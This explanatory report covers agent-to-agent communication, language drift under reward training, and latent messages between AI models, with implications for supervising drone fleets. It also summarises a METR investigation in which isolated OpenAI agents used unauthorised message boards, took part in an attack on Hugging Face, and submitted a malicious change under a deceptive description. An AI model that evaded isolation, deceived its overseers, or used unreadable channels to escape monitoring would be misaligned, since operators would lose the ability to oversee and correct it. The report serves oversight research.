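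Short messages also leave more room for two agents to understand a term differently. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a test that shows the agents the same events and compares how they apply each term. The agents are then restricted to terms on which they rarely disagree, and repeating the test later can reveal whether their use of a term has drifted. Disagreement fell by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with language models given extra training.

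Such a test checks that the machines agree with one another. A group of drones that all counted fishing boats as threats would pass it. To catch that mistake, the operator would have to take the test too.

### Rewards that ignore the wording

Many developers now train language models by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding only the final answer. Reid and colleagues credit such techniques with much of the recent improvement in agents' planning and tool use. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the reward does not require that reasoning to be in good English.

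Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare this method with training a model to imitate worked solutions. They measure drift as the gap between two sets of probabilities: how likely people are to write each possible text in reply to a prompt, and how likely the model is to write it. For a single prompt, the formula is

drift = Σ P(text) × ln [P(text) / M(text)],

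where P is the human probability, M is the model's, and the sum covers every possible reasoning and answer. The result is zero if the two match exactly and has no upper limit.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift stays below a fixed limit when a model is trained by imitation, but can grow without limit when training rewards only its answers. They also prove that loosening any cap on drift far enough would permit a higher reward. They conclude that developers cannot keep a model's reasoning readable at the frontier without giving up some performance.

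That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and a model produces the same reasoning but answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Its drift is about 0.88. If its accuracy rises to 99.9999 percent, its drift rises to 2.26, although every sentence is as readable as before.

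Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model kept people's mistaken reasoning but gave correct answers, the words would no longer have their original meaning. This is a fair point about problems that people usually get wrong, but a model could also improve by writing correct, readable reasoning more often than people do. The proof does not show how much drift a useful level of performance requires, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested that part of their theory experimentally.

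Sullivan and Koller tested whether rewards produce more drift than imitation. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on a collection of school maths problems called GSM8K. Each model went through five training runs with each method. To measure legibility, they cut the models' reasoning off at ten points and had three other language models guess the answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question.

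| Model | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility of reward training relative to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

A negative score in the last column means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training. The gap for Llama and Gemma remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so worse performance does not explain it. Qwen hardly drifted. It could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop writing once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller infer that models drift when they have to learn something new. This is plausible, but three small models and one set of problems are not much evidence.

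The readers in this test were other language models, so it does not measure how well people could follow the reasoning. Larger models show signs of the same problem. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who found that the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but reduced performance. They also cite a study by Jose in which removing the illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably harmed their results, so those passages were evidently useful to the models.

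Unlike the reasoning a model writes for itself, a message has to make sense to the machine that receives it, which limits how far one agent's language can drift alone. Sullivan and Koller found that separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma had more trouble following each other's reasoning after reward training than after imitation training. The copies had drifted in different directions, much as separately trained agents develop different codes. In a fleet of drones from several makers, such drift would probably cause coordination failures that engineers would notice. But drones trained together could drift together and still coordinate well. A monitoring program from the same manufacturer might then be unable to read their messages, even if it had trained on the same tasks.

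### Numbers instead of words

Developers can take a latent message from several stages of a model's calculation. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token. The model uses the last vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then picks one. It also stores some numbers from each layer in a cache so that it does not have to reprocess earlier text.

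A drone's model may be 60 percent sure that the next word should be "truck" and 40 percent sure that it should be "bus". If it writes "truck", the receiver may never learn of the doubt. CIPHER, one of several methods described in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), sends an average of the vectors for the possible words, weighted by their probabilities. Interlat, the method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), sends vectors from the model's last layer through a small trained converter. LatentMAS passes on the sender's whole key-value cache. According to *KVMARK* (2026), the receiving agent then continues as if it had produced the sender's work itself.

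Sending vectors instead of words is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is 16.6). A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, though much of that capacity may carry nothing useful. The sender can also express doubt in words by using a few more tokens, such as "probably a truck, possibly a bus".

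Several experiments have found that latent messages improve results. *KVMARK* reports that LatentMAS was consistently more accurate than text on tests of maths, common sense and programming, without extra training. In early experiments, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (*Latent Cache Flow*, 2026) used a trained converter to pass a summary of one model's cache to another. This produced 23 percent more exactly correct answers than text and was 8.5 times faster. Liu cautions against ranking methods by such figures, because the papers use different models, hardware and baselines.

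A better score does not prove that the receiver used what the message said. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, gave the receiving model either the message about the problem it was solving, a message of similar length about a different problem, or no message. On a set of harder maths problems called MATH-500, the smaller of two Qwen models scored 15 percentage points higher with the correct message than with none, and 8.33 points higher with a message about a different problem. The relevant content therefore accounted for only 6.67 of the 15 points.

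On GSM8K, the correct message lowered the smaller model's score by only one point. A message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.17 points, so the relevant content made up 5.17 points of that loss. Both effects reversed in the larger model, where a message about the wrong problem raised the score and the relevant content lowered it. The exact sizes are uncertain because the tests used only 100 problems for the smaller model and 60 for the larger one.

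This is a problem for supervising latent messages by translating them. Even a perfect translation would give only a message's content, and part of the message's effect on the receiver may have little to do with that. Engineers would also have to test what the receiver does when they change or remove the message.

Latent messages are hard to translate even roughly. *HyLaT* (2026), which proposes a method that combines latent messages with text, plotted latent vectors from five sets of test questions and found that they formed clusters by subject. An observer might therefore be able to tell that a message was about maths but not what it said, or that a drone's message concerned a target but not which one. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark meant to reveal tampering with a cache, but the watermark doesn't make messages easier to read.

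### A shared computer and a radio link

A message format that holds more information helps only if the link can carry the extra data. The table compares ways of sending 500 tokens, about a page of text, over a link that carries one million bits a second. The figures are for a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per token in each layer's cache.

| What the sender transmits | Size in bits | Time on the link |
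|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens of text | 8,500 | less than 0.01 seconds |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| The cache from one layer | 16.4 million | 16 seconds |
| One vector for each token | 32.8 million | 33 seconds |
| The cache from all 32 layers | 524 million | 8 minutes 44 seconds |

For two agents on one computer, these sizes hardly matter. A modern AI processor can copy the full cache within its own memory in less than a thousandth of a second, and the receiver does not have to process the text again.

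Drones on a radio link have the opposite incentive. Jamming reduces how much the link can carry and forces the sender to repeat what was lost, and a longer transmission gives the enemy more time to locate the transmitter. Researchers are working on ways to send less of the cache. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication*, agents send the cache from a single layer, and *KVMARK* cites a method that keeps only 10 to 20 percent of the positions in the cache. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sending only selected parts largely preserved performance. But even the cache from one layer is about 1,900 times the size of the text.

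Some latent messages could be small enough to send. Engineers could train two drones to exchange 64 eight-bit numbers, or 512 bits, which is only slightly more than the 464 bits in the English order to search the north road. A message that short would have much in common with the learned codes in the referential games.

Compatibility is another obstacle. *KVComm* (2025) limits its method to copies of one model or versions developed from the same original, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) also uses the same model for every agent. Different models need a trained converter between them. Rossi and colleagues built one that takes up only 13 megabytes, so storage on a drone is unlikely to be a problem. But engineers would have to train and test a converter for each pair of models in a mixed fleet.

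Latent messages would fit more easily inside the AI supervisor itself. Liu recommends them when agents work closely together, share a model, need speed and exchange intermediate results that the user does not need to see. Where people have to oversee the work, Liu recommends ordinary language. Several agents writing a mission plan together on a command-post computer could meet all four conditions for latent messages. If they used them, the commander would approve a plan in clear English but have no readable record of the alternatives and uncertainties the agents had exchanged. No public account suggests that Fury or any other military orchestrator works this way.

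### GibberLink

A message that people cannot understand by ear can still be easy to decode. In 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a London hackathon for users of ElevenLabs voice software. In their video, one AI agent calls a hotel about a wedding and another answers as the booking system. Once they establish that both are AI, they switch from English to chirps that sound like old modems.

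ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* explains that the developers had told both agents to switch to this sound if they believed the other was an AI. The agents did not invent the sound, which came from ggwave, an open-source program that transmits data as audio. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, each agent could trigger the switch only after the other had confirmed it.

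Both devices showed parts of the conversation as text on their screens. *First CHECK THIS OUT!*, a web page that quotes the project's instructions, adds that anyone can play the video to ggwave's public web demo and read the messages. A listener without the decoder would understand nothing, but the same is true of an encrypted military radio. An ElevenLabs employee called the method 80 percent more efficient, but the company gives no measurements to support that figure.

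### The OpenAI agents' message board

In a more serious case, people could mostly read the messages, but nobody had authorised them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to use a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

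Unauthorised communication and unreadable communication are different failures. Blocking the unapproved channel would have stopped the OpenAI agents' messages in any language, but it would not help an operator whose own armed force had approved latent messages for its drones. Requiring machines to write in English would not stop them from using a channel the operator does not know exists. The OpenAI agents used several such channels, as one of the investigators recalls in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, so even a complete copy of the main board would have missed some of their messages.

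Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. The messages were in clipped English, full of abbreviations, task numbers and names the agents had given themselves. The investigators could explain many of the messages, but found them "difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context". Some ordinary words had special meanings in the messages, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it was not supposed to have. The investigators decoded 4,489 of at least 5,855 files, or 77 percent. Most of the others were corrupted or incomplete.

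The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense. METR suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they already had much of the context. Identical munitions on one mission could likewise leave shared context out of their messages, and the operator might need that context to understand them.

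The three investigators also had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to search and summarise it. Those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The summarising agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. If an AI supervisor summarised its drones' messages in the same way, the operator might have only seconds to notice the problem.

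## How a misunderstood or unread message could lead to a wrong strike

Most messages in a drone mission are routine, and an operator loses nothing by not reading them. The dangerous ones change a target or remove a limit, and they do harm only if the machines act on them before anyone steps in. Harm could arise in at least five ways. An AI supervisor could mistranslate an order. Drones could repeat a false report until it looked confirmed, or keep following an old order after losing contact. An enemy could forge a message. Machines on opposite sides could also start a fight by reacting to one another.

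The more tightly machines are linked, the less time people have to intervene. Paul Scharre's 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents to weapons. In what Perrow calls a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to the next too quickly for people to contain it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several faults combined within 13 seconds, and the staff took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. Drones that send each other a target and attack it seconds later are also tightly coupled. Waiting for a person to approve each target would loosen the coupling but slow the attack.

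### A mistranslated order

Suppose a commander tells an AI supervisor to "keep the bridge clear", meaning that enemy vehicles must not cross it. The supervisor treats this as an order to attack any vehicle on the bridge. It writes a task for each drone, and the drones convert their tasks into flight commands. Every later message accurately passes on the wrong order. The drones' messages are consistent with one another, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

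The commander's best chance to catch the error comes before approving the plan. Readable messages would help a great deal if the plan stated the rule the drones would apply. The commander could see the error if the plan said "attack any vehicle on the bridge," but not if it only repeated the words "keep the bridge clear." After approval, the operator might still notice the drones gathering over the bridge and stop them before a bus arrived.

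An order may go through several such conversions. In a system like Fury, software might turn speech into text, the text into a mission plan, the plan into a task for one vehicle, the task into commands that the vehicle accepts, and the commands into movements and an attack. Suppose each of these five translations preserves the commander's intent with probability 0.99. The chance that one tasking survives all five is

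0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

Twenty taskings, each with its own order, require 100 translations. The chance that all of them preserve the intent is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A mission with 20 taskings would therefore have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error, and on average about one of the 20 taskings would be wrong. The 0.99 figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance that one translation preserves the intent | One tasking survives | All 20 taskings survive |
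|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.99 |

Most of these errors would not kill anyone. A drone might search the wrong field and find nothing, or a later program might reject a command that made no sense.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one translation doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real systems would probably break this assumption. For example, if all 20 taskings came from a single spoken order, they would share the first two translations. That would leave 62 translations in total, and the chance that all of them succeeded would rise to 0.54.

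A shared model could make the errors coincide even more. If one model writes the tasks for all 20 vehicles and gets "clear" wrong for one of them, it will probably get it wrong for all 20. In the extreme case, the taskings are either all right or all wrong. The chance of a flawless mission is then 0.951, compared with 0.37 if errors are independent. But in the other 4.9 percent of missions every vehicle has the wrong task, which would practically never happen with independent errors. The average number of wrong taskings per mission is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they are concentrated in fewer missions.

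CNAS considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make the same mistake in the same way, but a fleet running the same software could. Using a second copy of the model to check the first would not help much, because it would tend to misread the same words.

### A false report that looks confirmed

Drone 1 sees a bus through smoke and reports a missile launcher. Drone 2 looks at the same place and also reports a launcher, partly because its software takes the first report into account. Drone 3 cannot see the road and relays what it has received. The AI supervisor counts three reports and marks the target as confirmed on the operator's screen.

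Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a launcher 5 percent of the time. Three drones judging independently would all make the mistake in one case out of 8,000 (0.05³). If the second and third drones only repeat the first drone's report, the chance of three false reports is one in 20, or 400 times as high, but the operator's screen looks the same in both cases.

Drones that don't receive each other's reports can still make the same error if they use the same recognition model or if the same smoke obscures their view. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. CNAS gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, where waves more than 40 feet high crossed 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators.

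A fresh look at the target is the last chance to stop such a strike. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a remotely guided weapon at coordinates where they expected to find a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon's camera picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. Being able to read the coordinates did not help the crew. The church survived because someone was watching the video and could still control the weapon.

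Messages between drones would help the operator if each gave the original source of its report. "Drone 3 relays drone 1's sighting of 10:04" shows that only one machine has seen anything. "Launcher confirmed" is just as easy to read, but it would make the operator more confident in a mistaken sighting. The agents in the AI Village wrote to one another in plain English and still took an empty file as proof that a list existed.

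### An old order obeyed after contact is lost

Suppose drones have orders to destroy vehicles on a hill, and jamming then cuts them off from their operator. Twenty minutes later, friendly troops capture the hill. The operator orders the drones to hold fire, but the message never reaches them. If the drones can still communicate with each other, one may pass the old target list to another, which may treat it as new because it has just arrived.

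The longer a weapon can stay in the air, the longer its orders stay dangerous. CNAS compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be launched at a known or likely target. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar it finds by itself, so its orders have over 30 times as long to go out of date. The people who launched it may be unable to call it back. A Harpy destroys itself in its first attack, but a drone carrying several missiles could repeat a mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

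The last reliable chance to prevent this kind of strike comes before launch, when someone decides what the drones should do if they lose contact. If their orders lapsed after ten minutes without contact, the troops on the hill would be safe, but an enemy could end any attack by jamming the radio for that long. Armed forces therefore have a reason to let drones continue an attack after losing contact.

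Readable messages would help little on this path, because a "hold fire" order that never arrives has no effect, whether or not people can read it. They might help an operator who could still receive signals from one drone to notice that the group was sharing an old list.

### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force has tested networked bombs that have a preset response for when instructions are missing, and they needed it in the first test. Its Golden Horde programme modified the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, so that several could share information and divide up targets in flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reports that the added equipment included a seeker that could home in on GPS jammers, a radio and a processor loaded with the collaboration software.

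The bombs could choose tactics only from a "playbook" of group behaviours that engineers had defined in advance, along with the conditions for switching each one on or off. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum*, a fact sheet, states that the weapons would engage only targets or specific groups of targets that a person had selected while planning the mission. Rules of engagement loaded before launch listed the acceptable options and specified what the weapons should do if they found none. The laboratory therefore calls the bombs semi-autonomous, although when a person selects a group of targets, the software still chooses among them.

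A playbook could also keep messages as short as "play 4, target 2", in a code people had already documented. The laboratory does not describe the format the bombs used.

The first test took place on 15 December 2020, according to the laboratory. An Air Force squadron's story, *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), gives the date as 13 December and the place as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. An F-16 fighter released two bombs, which quickly established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules gave two other targets the highest priority, so the bombs worked together to identify those targets.

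The attack then failed because what AFRL calls an improper software load kept the collaboration software's guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without the updated target locations, the bombs hit a failsafe location.

The bombs had managed to communicate with each other, but a message inside the weapon did not get through. Anyone reading their radio traffic would have seen them settle on two targets, with no sign that they would land somewhere else. The failsafe made the fault harmless on a test range, but in a war it would protect civilians only if the failsafe location was still empty when the bombs arrived.

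Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said that the networked parts had performed well and that the team understood the cause of the miss. Engineers fixed the software and tested it in simulations that included the real hardware. On 19 February 2021, an F-16 released four bombs. AFRL (2021) reported in March that the bombs identified a target that appeared during the mission, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times.

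In the final test, at White Sands on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs. AFRL (2021) reports that all six joined a network with a ground station, which sent them a new high-priority target in flight. Two bombs made a coordinated attack on one target, and two others made a coordinated attack on a pair of targets. The software that timed the attacks needed no changes to handle the new arrangement.

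The Air Force did not field these bombs. AFRL had said after the first test that it did not intend to put the technology into service on the Small Diameter Bomb. It later cancelled planned flights with networked decoys and moved the work to the Colosseum, a test environment that combines simulated weapons with real hardware. The public record consists of three flights and 12 bombs, as reported by AFRL, which ran the programme. These flights are good evidence that weapons can coordinate within preset limits, but the sample is far too small to show how often they would fail.

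### A forged message

In the last Golden Horde test, the bombs had to act on a message from a ground station outside the group. An enemy who could imitate such a message might choose the target. Encryption and authentication make this difficult, but an enemy could capture a drone that still held its keys, break into the ground station, or record a genuine message and resend it later. A drone that accepted the enemy's message could then pass it on to the others, which would probably accept it because it came from within the group.

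CNAS argues that people have some natural resistance to false or mistaken orders. A soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces may suspect a ruse, and target coordinates that match the soldier's own base look like an obvious error. Autonomous weapons lack the flexibility to ignore an order that makes no sense in context.

Engineers can supply part of that resistance in advance by programming drones to refuse certain targets. Golden Horde's limits were stricter. If they also applied to updates in flight, a forger could only have redirected the bombs to another target that a planner had approved, but the laboratory's account of the final test does not make clear whether they did. Such limits would not stop a plausible forged order, such as one to attack a military truck park that refugees had since moved into.

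A readable log would let the operator spot a forged order, provided the order appeared in the log before the drones acted. If the messages were in a learned code, the operator could not tell the forged order from the others by reading them, which is why Darius and colleagues worried about false signals. The code would also make it harder for an enemy to compose a new order, but an enemy could still record a signal, watch what the drones did next and send the same signal again without understanding it.

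An enemy could also cause a wrong strike without sending a message, by exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour, which CNAS calls "behavioral hacking". If drones attack every active radar they detect, an enemy could place a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar beside a hospital. The drones' messages about attacking a radar would be genuine and readable, but the strike could hit the hospital.

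### Escalation between opposing machines

Suppose two countries have armed drones patrolling a disputed border. One country's drone turns sharply to avoid another aircraft, and the other country's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and opens fire. The first country's drones fire back, and each response triggers the next. CNAS considers autonomous patrols in a crisis plausible, since they would put no pilots at risk and could react quickly. The drones might attack something that would be a legitimate target in wartime, even though nobody had decided to start a war.

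Whether such a clash grows depends on how strongly each side's software responds. If each response is 20 percent larger than the attack before it, the tenth is about six times the size of the first attack, whereas if each is 20 percent smaller, the tenth is about a tenth of that size. At one response every two seconds, ten responses would take 20 seconds.

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a wrong strike that escalates. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compares it to stock market flash crashes, in which trading programs drive prices down sharply within minutes. He raised the same possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

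The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even when the extra volume came from other programs trading among themselves. The price of the contracts fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and by the end of that fall the number of waiting buy orders was less than 1 percent of what it had been at the start of the day.

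At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price then steadied and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

The causes of the crash remain disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who use very fast trading programs, made the crash worse by trading ahead of slower participants but did not cause it. According to Lincoln Daily News, the exchange said the mutual fund's sale probably did not set off the plunge. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. For weapons, the crash is still useful evidence that interacting programs can make a situation much worse than their owners intended.

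War would be more dangerous than the market in some respects. Scharre points out that no arbiter can call a "time out" between two armies. Even in the crash, the pause directly stopped only the trading that the exchange controlled. Some shares kept falling after the contracts began to recover, and minutes of a meeting held by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the two main US market regulators, record that one stock traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, but nobody can undo a strike. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps a market recover, but a side that has just lost ten drones has no similar reason to calm down.

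Regulators responded with a rule that halted trading for five minutes in any major stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed similar circuit breakers for military AI. In a battle, the two sides would have to agree on such a rule beforehand, or one would have to pause while the other might still be shooting.

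Comparing armed drones to automated trading exaggerates the danger in some respects. A trade takes a fraction of a second, and a program can make thousands of them. A drone has to fly to its target, and many drones can attack only once. Twenty drones fighting over a border would soon run out of ammunition, and people would then usually have to decide whether to send more. The comparison is more convincing for cyberattacks, which do not have to cross a battlefield, and for large fleets that are already in the air.

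The last good chance to stop a flash war is a delay long enough for a person to doubt what the machines report. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Nobody knows whether his superiors would have believed the warning if he had passed it on. Petrov had minutes to think, far longer than an exchange of fire between two groups of drones would allow.

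Making messages readable would hardly affect this path, because opposing drones react to each other's movements and attacks, not to messages. An operator might read "under attack, returning fire" from their own side, but only after the shooting had begun. Trading records from the 2010 flash crash were detailed enough for Kirilenko and colleagues to identify the account behind each trade and the order of trades within a single second, but experts still disagree about what caused the crash.

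### The evidence from real accidents

It is an open question whether an unintelligible message between machines has already caused a wrong strike. The accidents that CNAS describes had other causes. When an American Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18 fighter in 2003, for example, the chain of events began with a false missile track, probably produced by electromagnetic interference. The operators understood what the system was reporting but had no way of knowing it was wrong.

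To show that a message operators could not understand caused a wrong strike, investigators would need a recording of the message and evidence that the weapon acted on it. They would also have to show that the people in charge could not have understood the message in time, since neglecting to read a clear message would be an ordinary human failure. Armed forces seldom release such records. Outsiders only know why the first Golden Horde bombs missed because the laboratory explained it.

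## Whether one operator can supervise a fleet in combat

Readable messages are little use to an operator who has no time to read them. If each vehicle in a fleet of 40 sent a 20-word message in plain English every five seconds, the operator would receive 480 messages, or 9,600 words, a minute. An operator reading 250 words a minute without a pause would get through 2.6 percent of the messages, and it would take about 38 people reading at that speed to keep up.

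If software passed on only five messages a minute, the operator could read them in 24 seconds and have 36 seconds left to look at the map and make decisions. But the operator wouldn't know whether any of the other 475 messages mattered. In a system like Fury, the AI supervisor that the operator is supposed to check also writes the summary. If it mistakes "keep the bridge clear" for an order to attack every vehicle on the bridge, its summary will probably present those attacks as progress.

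A separate program could check the AI supervisor's summary. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest comparing an AI agent's account of what it did with the raw log of its actions. This would catch a supervisor that reported a drone as returning to base when the log showed it circling a village, but it would miss a mistake in the drone's own report, because the log and the summary would both contain it.

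Operators may depend on machine-written reports even without an AI supervisor. Shane Clark of the defence company Raytheon BBN told Popular Science that the robots in one Pentagon trial processed their pictures on board and sent back only notifications that a picture showed, for example, a door or a hazard. This saved network capacity, but an operator who doubted a notification had no picture to check it against.

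### How many machines one person can manage

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can reasonably supervise at a required level of performance. The simplest estimate uses two times: how long a machine can be left alone before its performance drops too far, and how long the operator needs to deal with it on each visit. While one machine runs alone, the operator can visit others, so

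fan-out = (time alone ÷ time per visit) + 1.

If a drone can run alone for 90 seconds and each visit from the operator takes 10 seconds, one operator can manage ten drones. With visits of the same length, an operator could manage 40 only if each drone could run alone for six and a half minutes. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the number of manageable drones can fall.

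| Situation | Time alone | Time per visit | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 390 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 |
| Patrol over a busy area | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 |
| The same, with 5 seconds to recall what each drone was doing | 90 seconds | 15 seconds | 7 |
| Under attack | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 2 |

An AI supervisor raises the fan-out by letting machines run alone for longer and letting one order cover a whole group. But an operator who can manage 40 drones on patrol may manage only two in combat. The formula also assumes that machines need attention one at a time. If jamming disrupts ten drones at once and the operator spends 10 seconds on each, the last drone waits 90 seconds for help.

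In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set one limit on size for all swarms, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. They tested how people cope when a swarm changes size, as it would in combat when drones are lost or reinforcements arrive. Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared from each clip, and the participants had to name its colour.

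Changing the number of drones by two from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. But after a small decrease, people tended to report at least as much effort as when the number had stayed the same, perhaps because the previous clip was still tiring them. When the number jumped by eight, accuracy fell. The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. Operators would then spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the experiment did not test.

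### DARPA's OFFSET trials

The best evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders during the programme's final field exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

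The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The commander started mission plans that the team had prepared, and added "tactics" to them, such as surveying the outside of a building. A dispatcher program could choose suitable vehicles nearby and translate the tactic into instructions for them. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

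Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level, or about 3.1 percent, although Adams and colleagues give 3.2.

Some periods were much worse than the average. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander was overloaded in 16.2 percent of estimates during the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload, the next day, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, far longer than an armed drone might need to attack the wrong target. The commander was struggling with a failing network and software problems at the time.

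Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its controls for three to eight hours a week, so soldiers with less practice might do worse. The workload estimates are also uncertain. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers assumed a typical value for visual workload, although the commanders depended heavily on what they saw. The algorithm that estimated workload had been trained on people supervising one simulated aircraft.

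Some of the vehicles were simulated. On the visitors' day, the commander launched 74 physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Popular Science gives higher figures for the programme, with one operator directing 130 physical and 30 simulated vehicles. Simulated vehicles are easier to manage because they never block one another's way or crash in high winds, as several real drones did on 17 November.

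The robots also had an easier job than weapons would have in a real town. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the robots looked up each tag in a list. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system recognising real objects might make more mistakes and so increase the commander's workload. They measured how busy the commanders were, but not how often they would have noticed a robot mistaking a bus for a missile launcher.

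The commanders found the work hardest when they could not rely on the software. One felt "red lined" by having to keep selecting vehicles individually because the automatic allocation could not be trusted. This happened, for example, on shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, when launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby. The same commander said the team was "flying blind" on one occasion when it kept issuing tasks even though position reports were at least half a minute late.

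Other people helped the commander by running the dispatcher, changing batteries, watching for safety problems and relaying messages. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided its people into five roles. Its commander planned the mission, and a separate operator converted the plan into tactics for the swarm. The trials therefore support the claim that one person can issue orders to a large group of robots, but not that one person can also do all the supporting work.

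### Ukrainian swarms with intermittent contact

Ukraine's armed forces use much smaller swarms in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that a typical swarm run by software from the company Swarmer has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two that carry bombs. Its crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator. That is one person per drone, so these swarms do not yet greatly reduce the number of people needed. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones and has successfully tested it with up to 25.

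The operator chooses an area to search, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones decide among themselves which of them attacks and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining bombs. They keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

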